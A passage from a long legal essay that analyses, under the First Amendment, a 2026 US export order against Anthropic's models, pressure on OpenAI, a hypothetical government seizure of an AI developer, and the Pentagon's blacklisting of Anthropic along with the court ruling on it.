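If the order was a valid export control, a court would have to decide whose speech it restricted. Anthropic had not tried to publish anything. Its weights stayed on its own servers before and after the letter, so even if weights were speech, the company could not claim that Commerce had stopped it from releasing them.

The company's foreign researchers had a somewhat better claim. Technical discussion between colleagues is speech, and if the order kept a scientist on a work visa from seeing test results or discussing them with the team, it restricted that speech. But Commerce aimed the order at releases of the models, and most conversation about them could continue.

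Users had the most direct claim, based on the right to receive information that the Supreme Court recognised in *Lamont*. Foreigners living in the United States, such as a Brazilian graduate student in Ohio, could have sued because the order covered them and the Supreme Court said in *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945) that they have freedom of speech. American citizens could also have sued because they lost access to both models, even though the order did not target them. The government would reply that Anthropic chose to shut everyone out. That reply is weak if the company had no lawful alternative, and Commerce should have known that a service with hundreds of millions of users cannot verify their citizenship overnight.

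These claims would probably get intermediate scrutiny. Commerce was worried about break-ins, not opinions, and courts have repeatedly upheld limits aimed at what software does, as Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argue in Lawfare. Users could also turn to Anthropic's older models or its competitors' models.

Under *Junger*, the government would still have needed evidence that the order reduced a real danger. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, shutting down Fable made almost nobody safer. If the testers had reached the full abilities of Mythos, which the public could not get anywhere else, the government had a strong case. A judge could have settled much of this in a day by having both sides run the jailbreak on a test network.

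The order also did not fit the danger well. It covered a Canadian programmer who used Fable to draft legal forms but not a criminal with an American passport. Nationality matters if the danger is a foreign intelligence service, and some anonymous officials did mention a group linked to China. But an order limited to countries of concern would have covered that threat, and the regulation Commerce cited was already limited in that way.

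### Eighteen days without a judge

*Freedman* would not have applied in full if a court had treated the order as a content-neutral rule about hacking. But *Thomas* would still have required standards that a judge can check, and the letter contained hardly any. Rozenshtein called it "standardless" on June 15, before its text was public. The published text supports his description. Its stated ground is a military-intelligence use that nobody has identified, so a company cannot tell how to qualify for a licence.

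Commerce also had no duty to justify itself in court. An "is informed" letter stays in force until BIS withdraws it or a judge sets it aside, so Anthropic or its customers would have had to sue. The Export Control Reform Act makes such a suit harder than usual because it exempts decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Someone can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or goes beyond what Congress authorised. This arrangement is close to the one that Patel found unacceptable in 1996.

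One customer, Legion LegalTech, did sue. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and relied on Anthropic's models. Its software team included Canadians working from Canada. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, and said it would seek an injunction while the case went on. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (The Next Web, 2026) quotes the company's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", since a company cannot win back ground lost to competitors during a suspension. Anthropic did not join the suit and said only that it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly.

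Legion's arguments were mostly statutory. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. It also argued that Fable and its answers are informational materials, which the International Emergency Economic Powers Act exempts from sanctions. Congress linked the two statutes, and the Export Control Reform Act does not allow Commerce to control items that the exemption protects. Harvard Law Review nevertheless treats the exemption as a limit on sanctions but not on export rules.

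Even so, the exemption has an exception for exports controlled on national security grounds, and the government would certainly rely on it. Legion would also have to show that access to a running model is informational material. Although a page of Fable's text looks a good deal like the books and films Congress had in mind, a service that can write and test software for hours looks much less like them.

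The court had little time to consider any of this. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of approved American organisations, and four days later Commerce withdrew the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, including for deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned on July 1. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

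As of early December 2026, no news outlet appears to have reported a ruling in Legion's case. The withdrawal gave the company most of what it had asked for, so the government could argue that nothing was left to decide. Legion could answer that officials cannot end a lawsuit just by stopping, since Commerce could send another letter. Courts accept that answer unless the government shows that it will not repeat the conduct, but Commerce could cite Anthropic's promises as a reason the dispute was over.

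No rule required Commerce to go to court or lift the order by any date. Defenders of the order can fairly call 18 days short, but the Supreme Court gave the government only 14 days to go to court over obscene photographs. The order ended when the company and the officials reached a deal, and its terms look reasonable. But an official who can switch a product off without giving reasons can ask for nearly anything in return for switching it on again, as the mayor of Lakewood could in return for allowing newspaper racks. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove 2026). The government can test for alignment if the word means resistance to hackers, but the First Amendment forbids it to demand alignment in the sense of agreement with the administration.

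Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a power to block dangerous models. He wanted that power to rest on an outside assessment and to include protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but the June order had neither.

### A request to OpenAI

On June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said it had limited the release at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned a general launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad release.

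Officially, the United States did not require a licence for AI models. On June 2 President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause saying that nothing in that section of the order authorises mandatory licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the export controls on Anthropic contradicted this clause and made the scheme voluntary "in name only". The claim of a contradiction is overstated, because the clause limits only what that section authorises and Commerce relied on a separate statute. The claim that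 the scheme was voluntary in name only is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI received its request while Anthropic's best public model was still switched off.

The leading case on informal pressure is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the other decision that the Supreme Court quoted in its short Pentagon Papers opinion. Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from corrupting books. The commission could not ban or seize anything, but it sent distributors lists of "objectionable" titles, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what they had done. One wholesaler pulled the listed books from shops and returned them to the publishers. The state argued that the commission had only given advice. The Court disagreed, reasoning that people do not lightly ignore "thinly veiled threats"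 from officials, and found that the commission ran a system of censorship without any of the protections that a formal one would need.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a unanimous Court applied the same principle to a regulator. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's top insurance regulator, had told executives at Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing their legal violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a speaker and try to persuade others to cut ties, but they may not threaten punishment to suppress views they dislike. Lower courts consider the official's tone, whether the official has power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

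On those facts, the request to OpenAI would be a close case on coercion. The government plainly had power over the company and had used it against a competitor two weeks earlier. Altman's message suggests reluctance. But nobody has published the request, and OpenAI described it as part of its ongoing engagement with the government. Without some evidence of a threat, a judge could reasonably conclude that a company with many other dealings in Washington had chosen to cooperate.

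OpenAI would also have to show that the pressure was aimed at protected speech. Vullo allegedly pressured insurers because of the NRA's views, and the Rhode Island commission tried to suppress books. Nothing public suggests that officials objected to the content of GPT-5.6's output. If the government could lawfully have ordered a short delay to test the model's hacking abilities, asking for the same delay does not violate the First Amendment. But the government could not avoid *Freedman*'s safeguards by asking informally if a formal order would have needed them.

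The voluntary scheme makes this hard to check. The administration reportedly finished the details in early August but did not publish them. In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the scheme covered. In the think tank's article, which he also wrote, Conner imagines officials approving the Republican Party as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democrats. A court would strike that down as viewpoint discrimination if it found out, but it might not find out without a published standard or a written decision.

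A developer that receives such a request can ask officials to put it in writing, cite their legal authority and state when the request ends. If officials respond with an order, the developer can challenge it. If they say the request is voluntary, the developer can decline, and any later penalty will be much easier to trace to the refusal.

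## Judging the seizure of an AI developer

If a developer refuses official requests, the government might try to take over the whole company. President Truman did this to the steel industry in 1952, during the Korean War. Hours before a strike was due to begin, Truman (1952) warned in his *Radio and Television Address to the American People* that without steel the country would have to stop making shells and bombs for soldiers at the front. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown* that the President had no authority for the seizure. Congress had refused to grant such a power in 1947, as The Saturday Evening Post's *American Hitler* (2022) recounts.

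The companies did not claim that Truman had violated their freedom of speech. Steel carries no message, and the seizure did not stop anyone from talking. The day after Truman's broadcast, Clarence Randall, the president of Inland Steel, attacked him on national radio and television.

Newspaper editors saw that a similar order could affect them very differently. On April 17 one of them asked Truman whether he could also seize newspapers and radio stations. Truman replied that in similar circumstances a President "has to act for whatever is for the best of the country", according to the transcript published by the Truman Library (1952). Time's *The Answer Man* reported that his press secretary called the question "purely academic and hypothetical". A week later, Truman dismissed the fuss as "hooey" and said that seizing the press had never occurred to him, according to another Truman Library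 transcript. He still claimed great inherent powers in an emergency, and when a reporter asked whether those powers had any limits, Truman told the reporter to read some history.

An AI developer's data centres are industrial plants, like steel mills. But the company also resembles a newspaper, because it publishes research, and perhaps code and weights, and its models answer questions from the public. If Congress had authorised the seizure, the company could not win as the steel companies did, by arguing that the President lacked the authority to act. Its First Amendment claim would then depend on what the government took and whether the company could still speak afterwards.

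### Taking books before a hearing

In October 1957 a police lieutenant in Kansas City, Missouri, swore that a magazine wholesaler and five newsstands were selling obscene publications. A judge issued search warrants without looking at any of the magazines. Officers spent three hours at the wholesaler's premises, and whenever one of them thought a magazine was obscene, they took every copy. They removed about 11,000 copies of 280 publications from the six businesses. More than two months later, the judge found 100 of the publications obscene and ordered the police to return the other 180.

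In *Marcus v. Search Warrant* (1961), the Supreme Court held this procedure unconstitutional. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, but the officers had no reliable way to separate it from protected material. Justice William Brennan called the seizure "the most effective restraint possible". A distributor can sometimes sell a book despite a court order and defend it at trial, but cannot sell copies the police have taken. Brennan also described how English governments had used seizure for censorship. King James I, for example, let his church commissioners confiscate printing presses as well as books.

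Kansas officials tried to be more careful. The attorney general named 59 paperback novels and gave seven books to a judge, who examined them in 45 minutes. The sheriff then took 1,715 copies of 31 titles from a distributor, who got a hearing ten days later. In *A Quantity of Books v. Kansas* (1964), the Supreme Court reversed the order to destroy the books. Justice Brennan wrote that taking every copy was "more repressive than an injunction", so the hearing had to come before the seizure. Only three other justices joined his opinion, but the Court later adopted the same rule.

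It did so in *Fort Wayne Books, Inc. v. Indiana* (1989). Indiana had seemingly found a way around the earlier cases by using a racketeering law to seize three adult bookshops and their contents before trial. Its highest court reasoned that the shops were assets of a criminal business, whether or not any particular book was obscene. The Supreme Court was willing to assume that the state could eventually confiscate a bookshop as it could a bank account or a yacht. But Indiana had brought the case to stop the shops from selling obscene books, and it had shown only probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that someone had broken the law. That was not enough to take books out of circulation. All the justices agreed on this point, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Fort Wayne Books, Inc. v. Indiana*. Police could still keep one copy of a book as evidence.

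A government that seized a model could not avoid these cases just by calling the weights a strategic asset. If it aimed to stop people from reading what the model produces, a judge should treat the seizure as a restriction on speech. Courts presume that books are protected, but no court has said that about weights, which makes the developer's case harder. *Marcus* helps the developer even if weights are not speech, because a developer's servers also hold draft papers, source code and letters to journalists. Officers who seize the servers take all of it together, as the police did with the magazines.

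### Closing a shop for other reasons

The government has much more freedom when its reason has nothing to do with speech. In 1982 a deputy sheriff visited an adult bookshop near Buffalo, New York, and saw customers having sex and offering it for money. State law required a one-year closure of any building used for prostitution. New York's highest court thought closure went too far, because an order against the illegal activity would have let the shop keep selling books.

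In *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.* (1986), the Supreme Court reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment did not apply to the closure. The *O'Brien* test did not apply because the prostitution, unlike burning a draft card in protest, expressed nothing. Courts examine a penalty like this under the First Amendment only if expressive conduct led to it, or if the law singles out people engaged in expression, as Minnesota's tax on newspapers' paper and ink did. The Court also noted that the owner could sell the same books elsewhere, and might have had a claim if he had shown that officials were using the health law as a pretext to suppress the books.

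Ferris Alexander owned a chain of adult bookshops and cinemas in Minnesota, and a jury convicted him of racketeering after finding seven items obscene. According to *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the trial judge sent him to prison, fined him, and ordered him to forfeit his businesses and almost $9 million. The government did not want to sell pornography, so it destroyed the whole stock, including thousands of items that no jury had found obscene. The Supreme Court held that forfeiting protected material as punishment for racketeering is not a prior restraint, as Sprong (1994) notes in *Sex, RICO, and Prior Restraint*. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that Alexander could open another bookshop the next day, provided he used money that did not come from his crimes.

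Four justices thought this was wrong. Justice Anthony Kennedy objected that the government had destroyed lawful books because their owner had sold other, unlawful ones. His objection is persuasive, but the majority's rule is the law. That rule would be of limited use against a developer who had committed no crime, because Alexander lost his shops only after a full criminal trial.

Officials can also use competition law to change how a publisher does business. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the government sued a news agency owned by its member newspapers. The agency's by-laws made it very hard for members' competitors to join. The agency argued that applying competition law to it violated the freedom of the press. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that the freedom to publish does not include a freedom to combine to keep competitors from publishing. The agency had to stop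 discriminating against its members' competitors, but it could still decide what news to report.

By the same reasoning, a court could order an AI company to sell a division it had used to suppress competition, even if that division writes research papers. But the government did not take over a publisher and run it in any of these cases. The *Arcara* shopkeeper could reopen elsewhere, Alexander could start again after prison, and the Associated Press kept its reporters and its wires.

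### The forced sale of TikTok

Congress came closer to a takeover in 2024, when it told the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose the American market. More than 170 million Americans used the video app, and Chinese law lets the Chinese government demand ByteDance's data. The statute banned distributing or maintaining the app in the United States from January 19, 2025, unless the President determined that a sale had ended a foreign adversary's control of it.

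In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. The statute regulated who controlled TikTok, and TikTok's lawyers could not name a case in which the Court had treated a rule about corporate control as a direct regulation of expression. But the government did not dispute that ByteDance could not complete a sale in time, so the law would in practice ban the app and burden its users' speech. The Court therefore assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and used intermediate scrutiny. Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have held that it applied, because TikTok selects and arranges videos, which is expressive activity under *Moody*.

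The Court upheld the law because the government wanted to keep Americans' personal data from China, a reason unrelated to what anyone said on TikTok. The justices gave "substantial respect" to the government's prediction that China might demand the data, although TikTok thought this unlikely. They also refused to strike down the law merely because a milder measure might have worked. The government's other reason, that China might secretly manipulate what users saw, is much harder to separate from content. The Court avoided that problem by finding that Congress would have passed the law for the data reason alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, was glad that his colleagues had not endorsed the argument about manipulation, because what one person calls "covert content manipulation" another might call "editorial discretion".

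Government lawyers defending a takeover of an AI developer would rely heavily on this case. It suggests that an order changing a company's owner gets no more than intermediate scrutiny if officials have a security reason, and that judges will largely accept the officials' predictions. The case would closely fit an order from Congress requiring a Chinese investor to sell a stake in an American laboratory.

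The Supreme Court's TikTok ruling is a poor precedent for seizing an American company. The justices stressed the "inherent narrowness" of their ruling and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate analysis. They relied on the role of a foreign adversary, and ByteDance had spent years negotiating with officials before Congress acted. Most importantly, ByteDance could have sold TikTok to a private buyer, who would then have decided which videos to promote. In a seizure, the American government would make such editorial decisions itself. The First Amendment exists mainly to limit that government's power over speech, so a judge should want much better evidence before letting it replace a publisher.

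### Searches for material meant for publication

Officials can also obtain a developer's files through a criminal investigation. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a police search of a student newspaper's office for photographs of a violent demonstration, although nobody suspected the newspaper of a crime. Congress responded with the Privacy Protection Act of 1980 (in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code), which generally bars officers investigating a crime from searching for or seizing material from someone who plans to publish "a newspaper, book, broadcast, or other similar form of public communication".

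The Act covers more than the traditional press. In 1990 the Secret Service raided Steve Jackson Games, a Texas publisher of role-playing games, while looking for evidence against an employee suspected of computer crime. Agents took computers that held a draft rulebook about hackers in an imaginary future. Three years later a federal judge found that the agency had violated the Act and awarded the company about $51,000. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fourth Amendment Meets the Fourth Estate* (2026), other cases have involved a man filming protests and a self-described citizen journalist filming inside a municipal building.

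An AI laboratory's unpublished safety paper would probably qualify as "work product", the category that the Act protects most strongly, because the paper contains its authors' conclusions and they intend to publish it. Investigators would usually have to ask for it or issue a subpoena, which the laboratory could contest before handing anything over.

The Act is a poor fit for weights because it protects materials that their holder plans to publish, and a company that keeps its weights private has no such plan. An open-weight developer, which does plan to publish its weights, could argue that they are "documentary materials", the Act's other category, which at least one court has read to include computer data. But the developer would also have to show that releasing weights is similar to publishing a book, and few people download weights to read them. If someone had used the model to commit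 the crime under investigation, officers could also argue that the Act does not protect the instruments of a crime.

The exceptions are broad too. Officers may seize material if they have reason to believe that immediate seizure is necessary to prevent death or serious injury, and officials would certainly invoke this exception if they thought a model could help someone make a weapon. Officers may also seize material from someone they have probable cause to suspect of the crime it relates to. This second exception usually does not apply when the crime consists only of possessing or sharing the material, but it does apply if the material is classified, concerns the national defence, or is Restricted Data.

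Even when the Act applies, it may not stop a search. At least one appeals court has held that officers need not state in their warrant application which exception they are relying on. The victim can sue for damages later, but by then the government has already read the files. Because the Act covers only criminal investigations and prosecutions, it would not apply if the President took over a laboratory under a national security statute.

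### An order in four parts

Suppose Congress passes such a statute. It lets the President take control of an AI developer if its models could seriously help a foreign government attack the United States. The President uses it against a company in Virginia whose newest model can break into well-defended computer networks. Foreign spies have twice tried to steal the weights. The order has four parts:

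1. The Army takes the company's data centres.
2. The Army takes every copy of the weights of all the company's models, and nobody else may run them.
3. The company may not publish anything.
4. Its 2,000 employees may not discuss their work with anyone outside the government.

Seizing the data centres most resembles the steel seizure, and the government would probably win on this part. Taking buildings and chips does not forbid anyone to speak, so under *Arcara* a judge might decide that the First Amendment does not apply. The company would answer that the statute covers only AI developers and that a data centre is its printing press. That is a stronger free speech argument than the steel companies had, and it might get the company intermediate scrutiny. To find out whether the government's reason concerns speech, the judge could ask whether the Army would have taken the same building if its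 computers had been forecasting the weather. It would have if it needs the chips for defence work. The judge should still order the Army to let the company copy its draft papers and source code before the Army takes the building.

The outcome for the weights depends on which model the Army is taking and why. If weights are not speech, the company has only a property claim, though its users can still assert their right to receive the models' answers. If weights are even partly expressive, *A Quantity of Books* is a serious problem for the government, because the Army has taken every copy without a hearing.

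The government would say that it could not give the company advance notice because someone might copy the weights to a foreign server. A judge could deal with that risk by ordering the company not to move the weights for two weeks and letting soldiers guard the servers until the hearing. At the hearing, the government should explain why it needs sole control. If it only wants to test the model, it can take a copy and leave the company with the original, just as police may keep one copy of a book. If it wants to keep out spies, it would have to show that guards and better locks would not work nearly as well. Intermediate scrutiny does not require the government to choose the least restrictive measure, so with good evidence about the attempted thefts and the model's abilities, it could well win control of the newest model. It would have little excuse for taking the company's older models, which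 students use for homework and which cannot break into computer systems.

**The ban on publication** is almost certainly unconstitutional. It would block a paper on hacking methods, but it would also block a report that the company's own model gives bad medical advice, or a statement that the seizure is illegal. In *Near*, the Supreme Court did not let Minnesota silence a newspaper because of what it had already printed, and this company may have printed nothing objectionable. The government would have to identify particular passages and meet Justice Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case for each one. It might meet that test for instructions that would let a thief reach the weights that week. Owning the company's computers does not exempt the government from the test, since the company's directors can write a statement on their own laptops.

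**Gag orders on employees.** When the order is issued, the employees are private citizens, and most have never promised the government secrecy, unlike Frank Snepp, who signed a secrecy agreement with the CIA. An order forbidding 2,000 people to talk about their work is therefore a prior restraint on each of them, and it fails for the same reasons as the ban on publication.

A government that took over the company could argue that it had acquired the right to enforce the employees' promises to the company. Nearly all of the employees will have signed agreements to keep trade secrets, and a court would probably let the government enforce these for real trade secrets, such as the details of a training method. The court should not let the government enforce a promise never to criticise the company, because the government would then be using a private contract to punish criticism of itself. In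 *Overbey v. Mayor of Baltimore* (2019), a federal appeals court refused to let the city enforce a similar promise against a woman who had settled a claim of police brutality and then talked about it online.

A judge can uphold part of the order and strike down the rest. The Army would probably keep the data centres and perhaps the newest model, while the company and its employees would remain free to speak. Officials may find that unsatisfactory, because an engineer who remembers how the model works can explain much of it to a competitor. They can ask a court to protect specific secrets, but they would have to identify them.

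### Paying the owner

The government might offer to pay for everything it took. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, and for a leading AI developer the sum could be hundreds of billions of dollars. Payment would settle the company's complaint about lost property but not a complaint about speech. In *Lingle v. Chevron* (2005), a property case, the Supreme Court explained that the duty to pay applies to takings that are otherwise lawful, and that "[n]o amount of compensation can authorize" a taking the Constitution forbids on some other ground.

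Jay Near's case shows why. Suppose Minnesota had paid him a generous price for *The Saturday Press* and then shut it down. Near might have been better off, but people in Minneapolis still could not have read what he had to say about their police chief. If the government seized an AI developer, the money would go to its shareholders, not to the researchers who could no longer publish or the users who could no longer ask the model questions.

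A voluntary sale differs from a seizure. In 2010 the Defense Department paid about $47,000 for some 9,500 copies of *Operation Dark Heart*, an Army officer's memoir of the war in Afghanistan, and destroyed them because it thought the book revealed secrets. The publisher had agreed to the deal and released a new edition with passages blacked out. An AI company may likewise sell its weights to the government and promise to keep quiet about them, provided it is free to refuse.

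Compensation can still affect how heavily an order burdens speech. Alexander lost his First Amendment claim partly because he could open another shop. A company that receives full payment, keeps its staff and can rent new data centres may be able to train another model within a year. If the order also barred its founders from working in AI, the money would do much less to restore their ability to speak.

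### When the government owns the model

A government that lawfully owns a model has much more control over its output. The First Amendment limits the government's power over other people's speech, but the government may choose its own message. In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), a Utah city displayed a donated Ten Commandments monument in a public park but refused a monument from a small religious group. The Supreme Court held that permanent monuments in the park were the city's own speech, so the city did not have to treat both groups alike. A federal agency could similarly train its own chatbot to explain and defend the President's policies. A user who found the answers biased could complain to Congress or use another model, but would probably have no free speech claim.

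It is less clear that every answer from a seized model would be government speech. In *Shurtleff v. Boston* (2022), a case about flags flown outside City Hall, the Court considered how much the city controlled the message and whether the public would think the city was speaking. Officials would never see most of the model's answers. If the service kept the company's name and logo, users might reasonably think the company was still responsible for them. The company could then object that the government was attributing statements to it that it had not made.

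Officials who dislike a model's politics may be tempted to seize its developer. An order to change the model's answers would face a strong First Amendment challenge, but officials might be able to take over the company and change the answers themselves. A judge should therefore closely examine the purpose of a takeover before it happens. Intermediate scrutiny is probably right if the planning documents are about foreign spies and network attacks. But if they include a list of political answers to correct, the government is trying to control expression and should have to pass strict scrutiny.

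Government ownership also gives users some new rights. A private developer may close a customer's account over opinions it finds repulsive, since the First Amendment does not bind private companies. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), an artist sued after Amtrak, the passenger railway, refused to display his political billboard at a New York station. Amtrak was legally a corporation, but the Court held that the First Amendment bound it as part of the government, because Congress had created it to serve public goals and the government permanently controlled its board. A temporary takeover might not meet that test, but if the Army ran the chatbot itself, the First Amendment would plainly apply. The Army could still block requests for hacking instructions, but it could not close users' accounts for opposing the war.

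Researchers who stayed on after the takeover would also become public employees, with less protection for what they say as part of their jobs. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect public employees from discipline for such speech. A researcher who wrote a safety report as part of her duties could not insist on publishing it. The Court left open whether the same rule applies to scholarship and teaching, so a scientist whose job was to write academic papers might have a better argument.

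Different rules apply when a government employee speaks on her own time. *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (1995) concerned a law that barred federal employees from accepting payment for speeches and articles, even on subjects unrelated to their work. The employees who sued included a postal worker who lectured on the Quaker religion and a microbiologist who reviewed dance performances. The Supreme Court struck down the ban for employees below the most senior grades. When an agency disciplines one worker for something she has already said, judges weigh her interest in speaking against the agency's interest in doing its job. The government needs a stronger justification for a rule that discourages thousands of people from speaking. It must show that the speech's "necessary impact on the actual operation" of the government outweighs the interests of all those employees and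 their audiences.

The order to the Virginia company's staff is harsher than that law, which affected only payment. The order would stop an engineer from telling a newspaper that the canteen was dirty or arguing at a public meeting that the Army should give the company back, though neither statement would reveal how to steal the weights. The Army could instead forbid employees to disclose specific classified information, such as the layout of the network where it keeps the model, and require those with access to sign agreements like Snepp's. An employee who refused to sign might lose her access and perhaps her job. She could then leave and write about her work before the takeover, as long as she did not disclose any genuine trade secrets she had promised to protect.

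## Judging an order to change a model, or a punishment for refusing

The government can try to control a model without taking over the company that made it, either by ordering the company to change the model or by asking for the change as a customer and punishing the company if it refuses. In February 2026, four months before the export order on Fable, the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with both but carried out only the punishment. Two federal courts have since ruled on that punishment, and they disagree. No court has ruled on an order to change a model, so a judge would have to reason from First Amendment cases about a parade, a wedding website and military recruiters.

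### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed the Pentagon to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history, mostly from undisputed facts, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 27, 2026).

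In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in e-mails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

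The Pentagon thought the military should make military decisions, within the law, and that a supplier should not add its own limits. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A commander has good reason not to want a system that depends on a phone call to its manufacturer. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, although Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later said in a statement carried by the radio station WFMD that the military needed "full access" to Anthropic's models if it was going to build them into sensitive systems.

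In January Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on military and surveillance uses of AI, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in its AI contracts. When the two men met on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei published his refusal on February 26.

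The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the firm a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase the technology out and threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He also forbade any company that did business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence.

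On March 3 Hegseth signed the formal designation. He relied on a 2010 law that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems when there is a risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. In *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a live blog of a later hearing, Parloff (2026) calls the designation unprecedented.

### How Judge Lin applied the retaliation test

Anthropic sued on March 9, and Lin temporarily blocked all three actions on March 26. In August she ruled for the company without a trial.

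To win a retaliation claim in the Ninth Circuit, a speaker must prove three things:

1. It engaged in activity that the First Amendment protects.
2. The government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing.
3. The protected activity was a substantial motivating factor in that response.

Lin found that the First Amendment protected Amodei's public statements and what he told Hegseth in person. The government argued that "no speech or expressive conduct" was at issue because the two sides were negotiating a contract. Lin disagreed, citing *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), in which the Supreme Court treated a union's bargaining with a state over pay and benefits as speech of great public concern. How the government should use AI in surveillance and war is at least as much a matter of public concern.

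The government did not contest the measures' discouraging effect on speech. More than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about doing business with it, and one partner had switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures took full effect. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the court that the punishment would deter people like them from discussing AI's dangers.

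The main dispute was over the government's motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", which Lin took as evidence that he was punishing its opinions, though the insults might only show that he was angry about the contract. Michael's four-page risk assessment is stronger evidence because it is an official document in which he gave the company's speech as a reason for the designation. He wrote that the risk from Anthropic had grown partly because the company was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

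The government could still have won by proving that it would have, not just could have, done the same if Anthropic had refused the clause and kept quiet. Lin rejected this defence for several reasons. The two restrictions had applied for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. The record contained no supply chain concern from before the dispute became public. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael e-mailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

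The government's account of the danger had also changed. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then said it feared that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. But the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it, and any AI supplier could in theory poison a model. The government also said this fear would remain whatever rights the contract gave it. Lin took that as an admission that Anthropic could not have avoided the punishment just by accepting the clause.

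Lin's ruling protected Amodei's criticism of the government, not Claude's weights or answers. An Army boot supplier could have brought the same claim if the Pentagon had blacklisted it for criticising the treatment of recruits. The ruling therefore does not settle whether a developer may refuse to change its model.

### When the government is a customer

The government has more freedom to react to speech by people who work for it. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a school board fired a teacher for writing to a newspaper about how it spent money. The Supreme Court ruled for him, but only after weighing his interest in speaking against the board's interest in running its schools. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court extended this balancing test to contractors. The contractor in that case collected rubbish for a Kansas county and had criticised its commissioners.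 The government wanted Lin to use the *Pickering* test, under which a judge gives weight to an agency's need for suppliers it can trust.

Lin refused because the Pentagon had done things that an ordinary customer can't do, such as forbidding other companies to deal with the supplier. A customer can only cancel its own contract. The government's lawyer agreed at the hearing that *Pickering* covers only keeping or ending a contract. Lin also thought that officials had denounced Anthropic publicly to deter other companies, which is an attempt to regulate an industry and has little to do with buying software.

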